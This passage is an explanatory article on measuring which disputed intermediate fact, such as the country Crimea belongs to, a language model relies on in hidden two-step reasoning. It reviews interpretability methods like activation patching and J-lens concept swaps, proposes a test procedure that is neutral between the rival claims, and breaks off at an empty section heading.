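# Testing which disputed fact a language model relies on in hidden multi-step reasoning

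## Two-step questions, disputed facts and what relying on a claim means

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Given the words "The highest mountain in the country that Crimea belongs to is", it will usually name a mountain. To reach that answer by reasoning, it must first choose a country. If the country is Ukraine, the mountain is Hoverla, in the Carpathians. If the country is Russia, it is Elbrus, in the Caucasus. The country's name appears in neither the question nor the answer, and the model might not write down any intermediate steps. Researchers have developed methods for finding which intermediate fact a model used, but they developed them on undisputed facts, such as who sang a particular song. It is an open question whether these methods work when governments, historians or scientists disagree about the intermediate fact, and whether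 someone could apply them to Crimea without first deciding which country it belongs to.

In the mountain question, only the step from Crimea to a country is disputed. Kyiv and Moscow agree that Hoverla is the highest mountain in Ukraine and that Elbrus is the highest in Russia. Crimea's highest peak, Roman-Kosh, is lower than both, so assigning the peninsula to either country doesn't change which mountain is the highest in each.

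### Hops, bridges and shortcuts

Questions of this shape are called two-hop questions because answering them takes two chained facts, the first of which the prompt leaves unstated. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The first hop leads from the song to Stevie Wonder, and the second from him to his mother, Lula. Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity, or bridge, which is the unstated item that links the hops. In the paper's notation, a subject *e*₁ and a relation *r*₁ give the bridge *e*₂ = *r*₁(*e*₁), a second relation *r*₂ gives the answer *e*₃ = *r*₂(*e*₂), and the whole question is *r*₂(*r*₁(*e*₁)).

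*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) contains puzzles that are closer to the Crimea question. Their first relation is "belongs to the country of" and their second is "has capital". The prompts pair a place, such as Oshawa, with the capital of its country and never mention the country. Asking for a mountain instead of a capital gives an undisputed version of the Crimea question: "The highest mountain in the country that Oshawa belongs to is", with Canada as the bridge and Mount Logan as the answer.

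A model that uses a bridge must represent it somewhere in its computation. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which revises the numbers it receives from the layer below. At every layer and word position, the model computes a vector, or long list of numbers, called an activation. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers translated a trained model's activations into words, layer by layer. By layer 5, where the model moved from the first hop to the second, the bridge already had a high probability at the position of the first relation. The pathway may be less localized in other models. Yang and colleagues expect it to spread over several layers and word positions in pretrained models.

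A model can also reach an answer without a bridge. If its training text often mentions a subject and an answer together, it can learn to associate them directly, which is called a shortcut. Suppose many Russian travel pages list both Crimea and Elbrus as holiday destinations. A model trained on them might complete the sentence with "Elbrus" because the two names often appear together, without having assigned Crimea to any country. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) describes the existing signs of hidden two-step processing as "suggestive rather than definitive" and hard to separate from shortcuts. The answer "Elbrus" alone is therefore weak evidence that the model placed Crimea in Russia.

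### What makes a fact disputed

In the research on settled facts, Yang and colleagues write each relation as a function that gives one object for each subject. They include only facts where that object is the only one or the best known. This causes no problem for Stevie Wonder's mother. For Crimea, it would mean choosing one claim at the outset, and choosing the best-known one would treat the more popular claim as correct.

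A disputed fact is a question of fact to which identifiable parties give incompatible answers. These answers are the candidate claims. The status of Crimea is one example. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andriy Sybiha, calls any country's recognition of Russian sovereignty there "legally invalid" in UNN's *Recognition of Russia's sovereignty over Crimea or Donbas by any country* (2026). Vladimir Putin has held to his own territorial demands in talks with American envoys, according to Daily Sabah's *Putin holds firm on Ukraine demands, offers brief cease-fire* (2026). *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a dataset of 118 million state media articles, includes a comparison in which a language model analysed Russian and Ukrainian coverage of the 2014 referendum with the country labels removed. The Russian coverage presented 96–97% support for "reunification", while the Ukrainian coverage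 presented an "illegitimate annexation".

A model that wavers between Ukraine and Russia may, however, be wavering for reasons that have nothing to do with any of this.

A model may not have learned a fact. A small model might put Oshawa in the United States, for example, and an atlas would be enough to correct it. An atlas can't settle which country Crimea belongs to, because the parties disagree about where to draw that border. Their dispute exists whether or not a model has learned about it. A model whose training text stopped in 2013 would probably answer "Ukraine" with no sign of conflict, because that text contained nothing about the annexation.

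Facts also change over time, but adding a date to the question usually deals with that. TRT World's *Crimea at the crossroads*, an opinion piece, recounts that Khrushchev transferred Crimea to Ukraine in the Soviet period and that other states recognised it as Ukrainian after independence in 1991. Russia annexed it in March 2014. The question "Which Soviet republic administered Crimea in 1960?" has one answer, and a model that names a different republic for 1950 is not taking sides. Adding "in 2026" to the mountain question, though, does not settle the disagreement. Dates still matter to a tester, the person or institution that runs the test and reports its result. In *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, a study of 251 disputed territories, Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) point out that the status of a dispute can change while a model's knowledge stays fixed, and they explore versions of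 their dataset that match a model's training cutoff.

Ambiguity can look like a factual dispute, but it is quicker to resolve. "The capital of Georgia" is Atlanta or Tbilisi, and the dispute ends once the speaker says which Georgia they mean. The disagreement over Crimea is partly ambiguity too, because "belongs to" has more than one sense.

Two people can give different answers on a matter of taste, such as which mountain in Russia is the most beautiful, without either being mistaken. Li and colleagues contrast territorial disputes with wedding customs. A person from one culture can agree that another culture does things differently, but rival claims to a territory "necessarily invalidate others". Judgements about what ought to happen are a harder case, since people do argue over them. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) includes in its statement bank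 the proposition that a fair peace settlement should require Ukraine to accept Russian sovereignty over Crimea. Somebody could accept that as a condition of peace while holding that Crimea is legally Ukrainian today, so a view about fairness does not supply the country that the mountain question needs.

### What "belongs to" leaves open

A country can administer a territory, hold legal title to it, or both. Li and colleagues distinguish the two in their data by listing each territory's claimants separately from its controller, the country with official authority over it. They could name a single controller for 161 of the 251 territories, but not for the other 90.

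Who administers Crimea is the easier question. The European Court of Human Rights' *Ukraine v. Russia (re Crimea)* (2021), a registry summary of a December 2020 decision, reports that both governments agreed Russia had exercised jurisdiction over Crimea after 18 March 2014. They disagreed about the legal basis for that jurisdiction. Ukraine called it "effective control", the term for power that a state exercises over land outside its own territory, and Russia asked the Court not to determine its nature. Specifying the relation between Crimea and a country therefore splits the running question into several, which are disputed to different degrees.

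| Wording of the first hop | Bridge | Answer | Still disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the country that administers Crimea | Russia | Elbrus | No, for the period after March 2014 |
| the country that most states recognise as sovereign over Crimea | Ukraine | Hoverla | Hardly: it asks what states do, not whether they are right |
| the country that holds legal title to Crimea | Ukraine or Russia | Hoverla or Elbrus | Yes |
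| the country that Crimea belongs to | depends on the reading | Hoverla or Elbrus | Yes, on at least one reading |

The row on recognition could change with events. TRT World's *US open to recognising Crimea as Russian in Ukraine deal* describes Crimea as still internationally recognised as part of Ukraine, and relays a report that the US was prepared to recognise Russian control. A change in recognition would be an ordinary change of fact, so adding a date to the row would be enough to account for it.

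Legal title is harder to treat this way, because the question can come up again even after everyone has agreed on who administers the territory. The European Court left the legality of the annexation outside its case, but found that it could not examine a complaint about the right to a "tribunal established by law" without determining whether the relevant law was Ukraine's or Russia's. For that decision, it assumed that Russia's jurisdiction took the form of effective control.

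The loose wording also limits what a test can show. Suppose a tester establishes that a model went from Crimea to Russia to Elbrus. The model may have used something like "Russia governs Crimea", which Ukraine accepts in its own submissions, or something like "Crimea is rightfully Russian", which Ukraine rejects. Finding that the bridge is Russia doesn't show which claim the model used. A tester interested specifically in sovereignty has to ask about legal title, and should also check that the model responds to the difference in wording. The running question keeps "belongs to" because people tend to ask it that way.

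### Truth, stated answers and reliance

Three different things can be asked about a model that has just produced "Elbrus".

Whether Crimea belongs to Russia is a question of international law and history, and nothing inside a language model is evidence either way.

Another is which claim the model would state if asked directly. In *Friend or Foe?* (2026), four models that disagreed sharply on other questions about Russia and Ukraine all assigned 75% to the same position on the annexation of Crimea in one Russian-language condition, and two of them did so in identical words. The paper suggests that the training data of all four contained so much international legal documentation on Crimea that later fine-tuning could not override it. That may be right, but it is an inference about the inside of the models from their output. The result also doesn't show how the same four models would finish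 the sentence about the mountain, because a model could favour one country's claim when the question is openly political and still use the other country in what looks like a geography quiz.

A model relies on a claim for an answer if removing or replacing its internal representation of that claim changes the answer in the way the claim predicts. If the model reached "Elbrus" through Russia, then replacing the representation of Russia with that of Ukraine, and changing nothing else in the activations, should produce "Hoverla", and replacing it with that of Canada should produce "Mount Logan". If the answer is still "Elbrus" after every replacement, the model probably took a shortcut, or else the tester has not found the right representation. Reliance is narrower than belief because it concerns one answer to one prompt. A model might rely on Russia for this prompt and on Ukraine for a question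 about telephone codes.

A tester could probably establish which claim a model relies on without deciding whether that claim is true. The predictions need only two facts, *r*₂(Ukraine) = Hoverla and *r*₂(Russia) = Elbrus, and both governments accept both. The tester doesn't need to assume a value for *r*₁(Crimea), the disputed part. A Ukrainian and a Russian tester could run the same exchange, see the same mountain come out, and agree on what the model had done while still disagreeing about Crimea.

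Courts do something similar when they decide one question without ruling on another. In an arbitration between Ukraine and Russia over the Black Sea, the tribunal had already held that it lacked jurisdiction wherever a claim would require a ruling, direct or implicit, on sovereignty over Crimea, as the law firm Aceris Law explains. According to the summary in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Publication of Award* (2026), Ukraine complained that Russia had reflagged two drilling rigs seized in the territorial sea of Crimea. The tribunal considered that it could judge the reflagging without addressing sovereignty, so it took up the claim, then dismissed it on other grounds. A test of a language model can also depend implicitly on a position about who owns Crimea, for instance if the tester discards every run in which the model gives the "wrong" mountain, or writes the prompt in terms that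 only one side would use. Some studies of stated answers guard against this. Li and colleagues measure "concurrence" between answers instead of accuracy, and the statement bank with the fair-settlement proposition labels its items pro-Russian and pro-Ukrainian to mark which side they support, not whether they are true.

The question is whether a tester can establish which candidate claim a model relied on for a given answer, using steps that all parties to the dispute could accept and without ruling on which claim is true. No published study appears to have run such a causal test on a disputed first hop.

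This matters in practice because the answer to a two-step question can hide the disputed claim behind it. Someone who asks a model who owns Crimea knows that the reply is a position and can weigh it as one. The answer "Elbrus" correctly names the highest mountain in Russia, but a reader cannot tell from it that the model may have relied on a position about sovereignty to reach it.

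## How causal tests find the intermediate fact when nobody disputes it

Researchers studying undisputed facts wanted to know whether the bridge appears anywhere in a model's activations and whether the model's answer depends on it. The second has been much harder to show.

### Measuring recall of the bridge

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector called an activation for each token at every layer. After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for each token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same calculation to an activation from an earlier layer. If applying it to a middle-layer activation at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" gives "Stevie" a high probability, the model has probably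 identified the singer by that layer.

Yang and colleagues used the logit lens to score how strongly a model recalls a bridge. They applied the lens to the vector at the last token of the description and recorded the log-probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder", then repeated this with "Thriller" in place of "Superstition". A model that resolves the description should give Stevie Wonder a higher score when the prompt names his song. In LLaMA-2, a family of open models from Meta, the score was higher for 71% of prompts in the smallest version and 78% in the largest, at whichever layer did best. Chance would give 50%. When they instead kept the song and changed the relation, for example to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'", the figures were 63% and 76%.

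A model could recall Stevie Wonder without using him to answer. Yang and colleagues tested for use by nudging the same vector in the direction that most increases recall of the bridge. They then checked whether the model's answer moved closer to its answer to the one-hop prompt, "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They compared the full next-token probability distributions, using the average of the cross-entropy in both directions. They did not check whether either prompt produced "Lula", so a model that is wrong about Stevie Wonder's mother can still count as using the bridge. The nudge brought the answers closer for 61–65% of prompts at the best layer, and larger models did no better than small ones. In the smallest model, recall and use occurred together in at most 46% of cases, against 25% by chance.

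These average margins are modest, but results vary widely between types of question. For questions about the president of the country with a given anthem, recall rose in more than 90% of cases at all three model sizes. One of these prompts uses the anthem of Artsakh, the breakaway republic in Nagorno-Karabakh. Governments disagreed about whether Artsakh was a country, but not about whether the anthem was Artsakh's, so even this prompt doesn't test a disputed first hop.

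### Where the hops happen, and what the 66% counts

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the layers in which six open models resolve each hop. They used Patchscopes, a method that copies an activation into a second prompt and has the model describe it. The second prompt contained short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, followed by a placeholder. The researchers replaced the placeholder's activation with one from the original question, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". If the model then wrote about John Lennon, they concluded that the activation encoded him.

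Among questions the models answered correctly, Patchscopes found the bridge at the end of the first-hop phrase in 46–75% of cases, depending on the model. In the 40-layer version of LLaMA 2, the bridge first appeared there at about layer 8 on average, and the answer first appeared at the end of the prompt at about layer 17. So the models seemed to do the first hop in earlier layers and the second hop in later ones.

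This order suggested that a model may fail because it identifies John Lennon too late, after the layers that store facts about his marriage. Biran and colleagues tested this idea by saving an activation from a later layer, then rerunning the same prompt with that activation written into an earlier layer at the same position. This gave the model more layers in which to find the answer. They call the method back-patching and report that it can produce the correct answer in up to 66% of previously incorrect cases.

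The 66% figure comes from 202 chained questions that Pythia 6.9B got wrong even though it completed each hop correctly on its own. The researchers tried many combinations of source and target layer for each question, and counted a success if at least one gave the right answer. A 32-layer model like this one has 496 ways to move an activation from a later layer to an earlier one. The 66% is therefore the share of these failures that someone could repair by choosing the best layers in hindsight. It doesn't measure how often a pair of layers fixed in advance would work, and with so many attempts per question, some of the repairs may be luck. In the other five models, the share ranged from 32% to 63%.

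### Activation patching, step by step

Back-patching is a special case of activation patching, in which a tester replaces an activation in one run of a model with an activation from another run, called the donor, and measures how the output changes. The two runs usually have different prompts. Here is how activation patching would work on the Oshawa question, where Canada is the bridge and Mount Logan is the answer.

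1. Run the model on a donor prompt, "The highest mountain in the country that Osaka belongs to is", and save the activation at one layer and one position, for instance the last token of "Osaka".
2. Run the Oshawa prompt unchanged and record the probabilities of Mount Logan and Mount Fuji.
3. Run the Oshawa prompt again, overwriting the activation at the matching layer and position with the saved one. The model recomputes everything that comes after it.
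4. Compare the probabilities. If Mount Fuji has gained and Mount Logan has lost, something in the saved activation affects the answer.
5. Repeat at other layers and positions to see where the effect is strongest.

A patch copies the entire activation vector, so a changed answer doesn't show which part of the vector was responsible. In the lowest layers, the activation at "Osaka" encodes little except the name, so patching it is much like typing a different city. In the highest layers, an activation may already encode Mount Fuji. Japan might be present somewhere in between. A tester can narrow down which part was responsible by using several donors.

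| Donor prompt asks for | Expected answer to the Oshawa question | What a different result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| the highest mountain in Osaka's country | Mount Fuji | The model doesn't use the country at this layer and position |
| the currency of Osaka's country | Mount Fuji | "Yen" would mean that the patch carried over the question or its answer |
| the anthem of Winnipeg's country | Mount Logan | The patch disrupts the run even when the country stays the same |
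| the next step in a bread recipe | no shift towards Mount Fuji | Disruption alone favours Mount Fuji |

The currency donor is the most informative. Like the mountain question about Osaka, it has Japan as its bridge, but it gives the model no reason to work out Japan's highest mountain. If patching from it still produces "Mount Fuji", the patch most likely carried Japan, and the Oshawa run supplied the request for a mountain. The Winnipeg and bread donors measure how much damage any patch does.

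### The Jacobian lens

A more recent method changes much less of an activation. It swaps one concept for another and leaves the rest of the vector in place. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) developed it on Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, starting from a new way to read activations.

The logit lens assumes that every layer encodes concepts in the same way as the last one. This is roughly true of the later layers, but readings from earlier layers often make no sense. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, instead measures how changes at an earlier layer affect the final one. A small change to the activation at layer ℓ and position *t* passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vectors at that position and later ones. The effect is approximately linear, and a matrix called the Jacobian describes it. Each entry gives how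 much one number in a final vector changes per unit of change in one number of the earlier vector.

The Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt, because a model puts the same concept to different uses in different texts. Gurnee and colleagues wanted the general tendency, so they took the average over a thousand prompts resembling training text, and over all pairs of positions in them where *t*′ is at or after *t*:

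*J*(ℓ) = E[∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)]

Here *h* is an activation and E stands for the average. To read an activation from layer ℓ, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual last steps:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*J*(ℓ) *h*))

*W* is the unembedding matrix, norm is the rescaling that the model does before applying *W*, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of the tokens that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. If *J*(ℓ) is the identity matrix, the formula gives the logit lens.

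Each token in the vocabulary also has a J-lens vector at each layer, which is the token's row in the product *W J*(ℓ). *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes this vector as the direction that raises the token's score most steeply, averaged over contexts. A tester can therefore use the same vector to detect a concept and to insert it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes this as a major advantage over the logit lens, which is mainly a tool for reading activations.

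In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that a single token can name, which limits the choice of bridge. Many country names are single tokens, and one experiment by Gurnee and colleagues used sixteen pairs of them, but "Bosnia and Herzegovina" would be a problem. The lens's readings are also mostly noise in the first third of the layers. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, they are useful from about 38% to about 92% of the way through the layers. Computing the lens requires the model's activations, so outsiders can apply it only to open models unless a developer cooperates.

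### The swap

To exchange "spider" for "ant", a tester takes the J-lens vectors of both tokens and places them side by side as the two columns of a matrix, *V* = [*v*ₛ *v*ₐ]. Multiplying the activation by the pseudoinverse of this matrix, *c* = *V*†*h*, gives two numbers, the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activation. The operation σ exchanges the two numbers, and the tester writes the difference back:

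*h*′ = *h* + *V*(σ(*c*) − *c*)

If the activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the formula removes 4.5 units of "spider" and adds 4.5 of "ant". It doesn't change the part of the activation at right angles to both vectors.

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens showed it in the middle layers. The model's top answer was 8. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" at every position, it became 6. Merely damaging the computation might also have displaced the 8, but there would have been no particular reason for the new answer to be the number of legs on an ant.

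They also applied one swap to several questions. In prompts about the capital, language and continent of France, exchanging the "France" vector for the "China" vector made the model give China's instead. These prompts name the country openly, so they have no hidden first hop. But the results show that different parts of the model can use the same vector to look up different facts about the country, which a two-hop test on a country depends on.

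A more systematic test used 50 two-hop prompts, with each replacement drawn at random from the same category as the true bridge. A swap counted as a success only if the answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top answer. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each gave that answer in 70% of trials, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so in 54%. With only 50 prompts, these figures could easily be off by ten percentage points. But a random disturbance would very rarely make one specific wrong answer the model's top answer.

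Swapping "spider" for "ant" could also change the answer from 8 to 6 without the model counting an ant's legs, if the vector for "spider" overlaps slightly with the vector for "8" and the one for "ant" with "6". To check this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the animal with direct swaps of the answer, applying each at different ranges of layers. If the animal swap worked only through this overlap, both kinds of swap should take effect at the same depth. Instead, across the successful trials in Sonnet 4.5, swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, so the model was evidently still using the animal to get to the number. Because this is a median, it rules out overlap as the general explanation, but not for every prompt.

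### How much of a concept does the work

A J-lens vector might be only one of several ways a model represents an unspoken bridge. To compare it with an alternative, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for each bridge without using the lens. For China, they would average the activations from many prompts that imply China through different clues and ask different things about it, then subtract the average for all the bridges in the set. The varied prompts serve the same purpose as the currency donor for Osaka. Anything specific to one wording or question tends to average out, leaving what the prompts have in common, which is China.

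They then split each probe into two parts. One part lay in what they call the J-space, the set of positively weighted sums of a small number of J-lens vectors, and accounted for only about 10–15% of the probe's variance. The other part was the remainder. They ran the swap on 90 two-hop prompts with each part separately.

- Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, about the same as the 60% for plain J-lens vectors.
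- Swapping the remainder did so in 28%.
- Swapping the remainder while holding the relevant J-space values fixed, as they were in the undisturbed run, did so in 6%.

The remainder's effect fell from 28% to 6% when the researchers blocked later layers from writing the new concept into the J-space, which suggests that the remainder worked mostly by causing those layers to write it there. The strongest signal for "Russia" in an activation may therefore come from a part that hardly affects the answer. The same caution applies to probes for whether a model treats a claim as true, which a later section discusses.

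### A concept can be readable and unused

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude short Spanish passages that never named the language. They gave the model four kinds of task: naming the language, answering a question that depended on it, continuing the passage, and spotting whether the passage switched to another language. The J-lens showed "Spanish" at similar rates in all four.

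They then replaced "Spanish" with "French". The model now answered "French" when asked to name the language. Its answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, and from the peseta to the franc when asked for the currency before the euro. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed an inserted French sentence. The results were similar across eight passages. The model must have had information about the language to do those last two tasks well, but it was not taking that information from the readable word "Spanish".

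A model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. Claude can break lines of text at about the right width, which requires some record of how many characters the line contains, yet no numbers appeared in the lens while it did so. When the researchers asked for the count directly, numbers appeared, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. So if a tester finds "Russia" in the activations during the Crimea question, it is only a candidate for the bridge, and if no country appears, the model may still have used one. The tester needs an intervention to settle either case.

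### Keeping shortcuts out

Swaps can reveal which intermediate fact a model relies on only if the model uses one, and a model can answer many two-hop questions without one. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, checked an earlier set of questions about celebrities against a public collection of training text. For 85% of the questions, the subject and the answer appeared together in at least one document, so a model could have learned to connect the two directly.

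They built a new set without this weakness. They searched about 4.8 billion documents and removed every question whose subject and answer appeared in the same document, under any of their common names, which left 7,232 questions. Then, for each model, they removed the questions it could guess. For example, if a model correctly names the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, but gives the same answer when the prompt replaces her name with "the person", it may just be naming a country that often hosts events. Biran and colleagues had introduced this check, along with a version that drops the relation. They discarded the Lennon question for any model that answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is".

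Yang, Kassner and colleagues tested 41 models on the remaining questions, counting only those for which a model got both separate facts right. The best models of the time answered 8% of the chained questions correctly without writing out any steps. On a comparable set without these precautions, average scores were about three times as high. Accuracy depended heavily on the type of bridge. When the bridge was a country, GPT-4o answered 84.5% correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 82.6%. When it was a year, both scored about 6%. The country figures rest on at most 166 questions, most of them about anthems, and both models are now old. Still, the results are encouraging for tests of territorial disputes, where the bridge is normally a country.

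Their selection rules are less helpful in that respect. The rules exclude any single fact with more than one answer, which would remove many disputed facts. The search for shared documents would also make Crimea hard to use, since a single gazetteer that lists both Crimea and Elbrus rules out the pair. A tester might have to look for less familiar places in the same territory, or less familiar facts about the two countries, to find questions that pass.

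### Does the bridge have to come first?

The results from *Hopping Too Late* suggest that the bridge appears in the lower layers and the answer in higher ones. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that this order looks general only because most studies stopped at two hops. They tested two fairly small models, GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B, on questions with up to four hops and recorded the first layer at which Patchscopes could read each entity.

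On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer became readable at the end of the prompt at layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge became readable at the subject only at layer 5.6. On two-hop questions, the averages followed the expected order, with the bridge at layer 4.6 and the answer at layer 10.1. But among the 258 two-hop questions for which Patchscopes could read both, the answer became readable before the bridge in 37%. This share rose to 46% with three hops and 70% with four.

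Liu and colleagues explain this by treating an answer as the combined product of several routes. For the Oshawa question, their formula would look like this:

P(Mount Logan) ≈ P(hops) × P(Canada | Oshawa) × P(Mount Logan | Canada) + P(direct) × P(Mount Logan | direct) + other routes

P(hops) is the weight of the route through Canada, and P(direct) is the weight of a route that recalls the mountain straight from the prompt. To estimate how much the direct route matters, the researchers added random noise to the subject in one run, then copied activations from that run into a normal one. In GPT-J, copying them into the lower layers at the end of the prompt hurt the right answer more than copying them in at the subject. In Llama 3, the stronger model, copying them in at the subject hurt more. The researchers took this to suggest that weaker models rely more on direct recall.

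The 37% measures when an answer becomes readable, which, as the Spanish passages show, may not be when the model uses it. Patchscopes can also produce common names, such as countries, by accident when it reads from very low layers. Liu and colleagues filtered the output for this, and the inversion on longer questions remained. In other cases the order does hold, and an intervention confirms it. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 rising to the top at successively later layers, and activation patching showed that the same depths mattered for the result. Few training documents would contain that exact sum, so the model probably had no stored answer to recall early.

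Liu and colleagues do undermine evidence based on the order in which facts become readable. Whether Canada becomes readable before or after Mount Logan doesn't prove whether the model used Canada to reach its answer. The depth control for the spider swap is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares the layers at which interventions change the answer. But a tester who cares about one particular question would have to run the control on that question, because a median across many prompts could easily hide a minority that work differently.

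### What a failed swap can mean

Even with undisputed facts, 30% of the swaps on Sonnet 4.5 failed to make the predicted answer the model's top answer. For example, a tester might replace "Canada" with "Japan" in the Oshawa question, and the model might still answer "Mount Logan".

The model may have associated Oshawa directly with Mount Logan without going through Canada, though this is unlikely for this pair. Swapping the country would not affect that shortcut. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position across a wide band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Accuracy on the two-hop prompts fell almost to zero, while scores on multiple-choice questions and other tasks that need only shallow recall or classification barely changed. A direct association between a place and a mountain would presumably survive this removal too.

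A swap may also fail because the tool is unsuited to the task. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and number words across sixteen kinds of question, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded at normal strength and 101 at double strength, so at least some of the failures happened because the intervention was too weak. Failures were concentrated where the original concept had registered only weakly in the lens before the swap. Countries did best and number words worst, and the researchers could not tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them in directions that the lens misses. A tester can check for these problems by measuring how strongly "Canada" registers beforehand and by trying the same swap on other questions about Oshawa's country. If the capital changes to Tokyo and the currency to the yen but the mountain stays the same, the swap works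 and the model is getting the mountain from somewhere else.

Redundancy is the hardest case to recognise. The model may go through Canada and also recall Mount Logan directly, with either route enough to produce the answer. Yang and colleagues and Biran and colleagues both expect models to combine several pathways, so this is unlikely to be rare. A tester who records only the top answer would miss it. If the swap raises the probability of "Mount Fuji" from 0.1% to 20% while "Mount Logan" stays in the lead, the model was relying partly on Canada. The tester can then try to block the other route, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they held the J-space fixed. The tester could, for example, remove the direction for "Logan" from the layers below the point where the country normally takes effect, then repeat the swap. If "Mount Fuji" now comes out on top, the first swap failed to change the top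 answer because the model could also recall Mount Logan directly.

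## A test that does not mark any claim as correct

Tests on settled facts start from an answer key. The researchers know that Stevie Wonder sings "Superstition" and that Lula is his mother, and they use these facts to decide which questions to keep, which bridge to look for and how to score the result. A key for the Crimea question would have to name a country. To avoid naming one, a tester has to replace the key at each step that uses it.

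### Where the answer key comes in

The answer key decides which questions count. Yang, Kassner and colleagues take their facts from Wikidata, a public database, and count a chained question only if the model's answers to both separate hops match the Wikidata entries. Liu and colleagues analyse only the questions that a model gets right at every step, which leaves 233 of 1,093 two-hop questions for GPT-J and 609 of 1,330 for Llama 3. This makes sense for questions about songs, because a model that doesn't know who sings a song can't be using the singer as a bridge.

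For a disputed fact, the same filter determines the result in advance. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates model size from the facts models know, gives examples of Wikidata recording one side's claim. Wikidata places Cape Plaka, in Crimea, in Ukraine, and Loaita Cay, one of the Spratly Islands, in Vietnam, though China and the Philippines also claim the cay. A tester who filtered by Wikidata would discard any run in which a model placed Cape Plaka in Russia. In most of the remaining runs, the model would use Ukraine as the intermediate step, and the tester might report that models rely on Ukraine's claim.

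Some smaller filters have a similar effect. Yang, Kassner and colleagues drop a fact if every open model they tested gets it wrong, because this usually meant that the answer key was wrong or the fact was obscure. For a disputed place, it might mean that all the models favour the other claimant. They also drop outputs that list several possible answers, such as three national anthems in a row, but a test of disputed facts should record when a model answers the Crimea question with both mountains.

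The key also determines which bridge the tester looks for, as when Gurnee and colleagues looked for "spider" in the question about webs. Someone who looked only for "Ukraine" might find a faint signal for it and not notice that the signal for "Russia" was stronger.

Then there is the score. Liu and colleagues measure the effect of an intervention as

effect = P(correct answer, untouched run) − P(correct answer, patched run)

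Suppose the answer key lists Hoverla, but the model goes from Crimea to Russia to Elbrus. If the model gives "Hoverla" a probability of 0.02, that probability can't fall by more than 0.02, whatever the tester removes. A tester using this score would conclude that the country hardly matters, even though the model's answer, Elbrus, depends on it.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, use a score closer to what the Crimea question requires. They gave small open models chains of made-up facts about invented words and had them write out each step. They then replaced the activations at one step with activations from a run in which that step had a different result. A trial counted as a success only if the final answer changed to the one the replacement implied. In Qwen3-4B, this happened in 76.9% of trials, compared with 11.3% when they inserted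 the same activations at a random position. The score depends on what the inserted step implies, so it would work equally well for a false step. They kept only the runs that began with a correct answer, but for made-up facts "correct" just means consistent with the prompt. The prompt for the Crimea question does not supply such facts.

### The procedure

The following procedure is a new design that combines parts of these published methods, and no published study appears to have run it.

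1. List the candidate claims, using the parties' own official statements.
2. Choose a second hop that gives a different answer for each claim and on which the parties agree.
3. Ask the model the second hop on its own for every candidate ("The highest mountain in Ukraine is", and so on). If the model fails for any of them, choose another second hop.
4. Ask the full question without naming a candidate. Record the probability of each candidate's answer, of refusals and of anything else.
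5. Read the strength of every candidate in the middle layers.
6. Remove the candidates' representations one at a time, recording all the probabilities again after each removal.
7. Swap the candidates with each other, and swap each of them for an uninvolved country, such as Canada.
8. Repeat the removals with unrelated directions of the same size.
9. Run the same interventions on settled questions that have the same countries as bridges, and repeat the whole test with several wordings.

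The nearest published experiment seems to be in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026). The researchers strengthened a direction associated with Taiwan in the activations of Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and prompted it with "What's on your mind?" The model normally responded with an offer to help, but now it generated a statement that the Chinese government was the only legitimate government of China. So changing activations can elicit a claim about sovereignty, but answering this question didn't require a second hop or a fact about Taiwan.

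### Who chooses the claims, and what to call them

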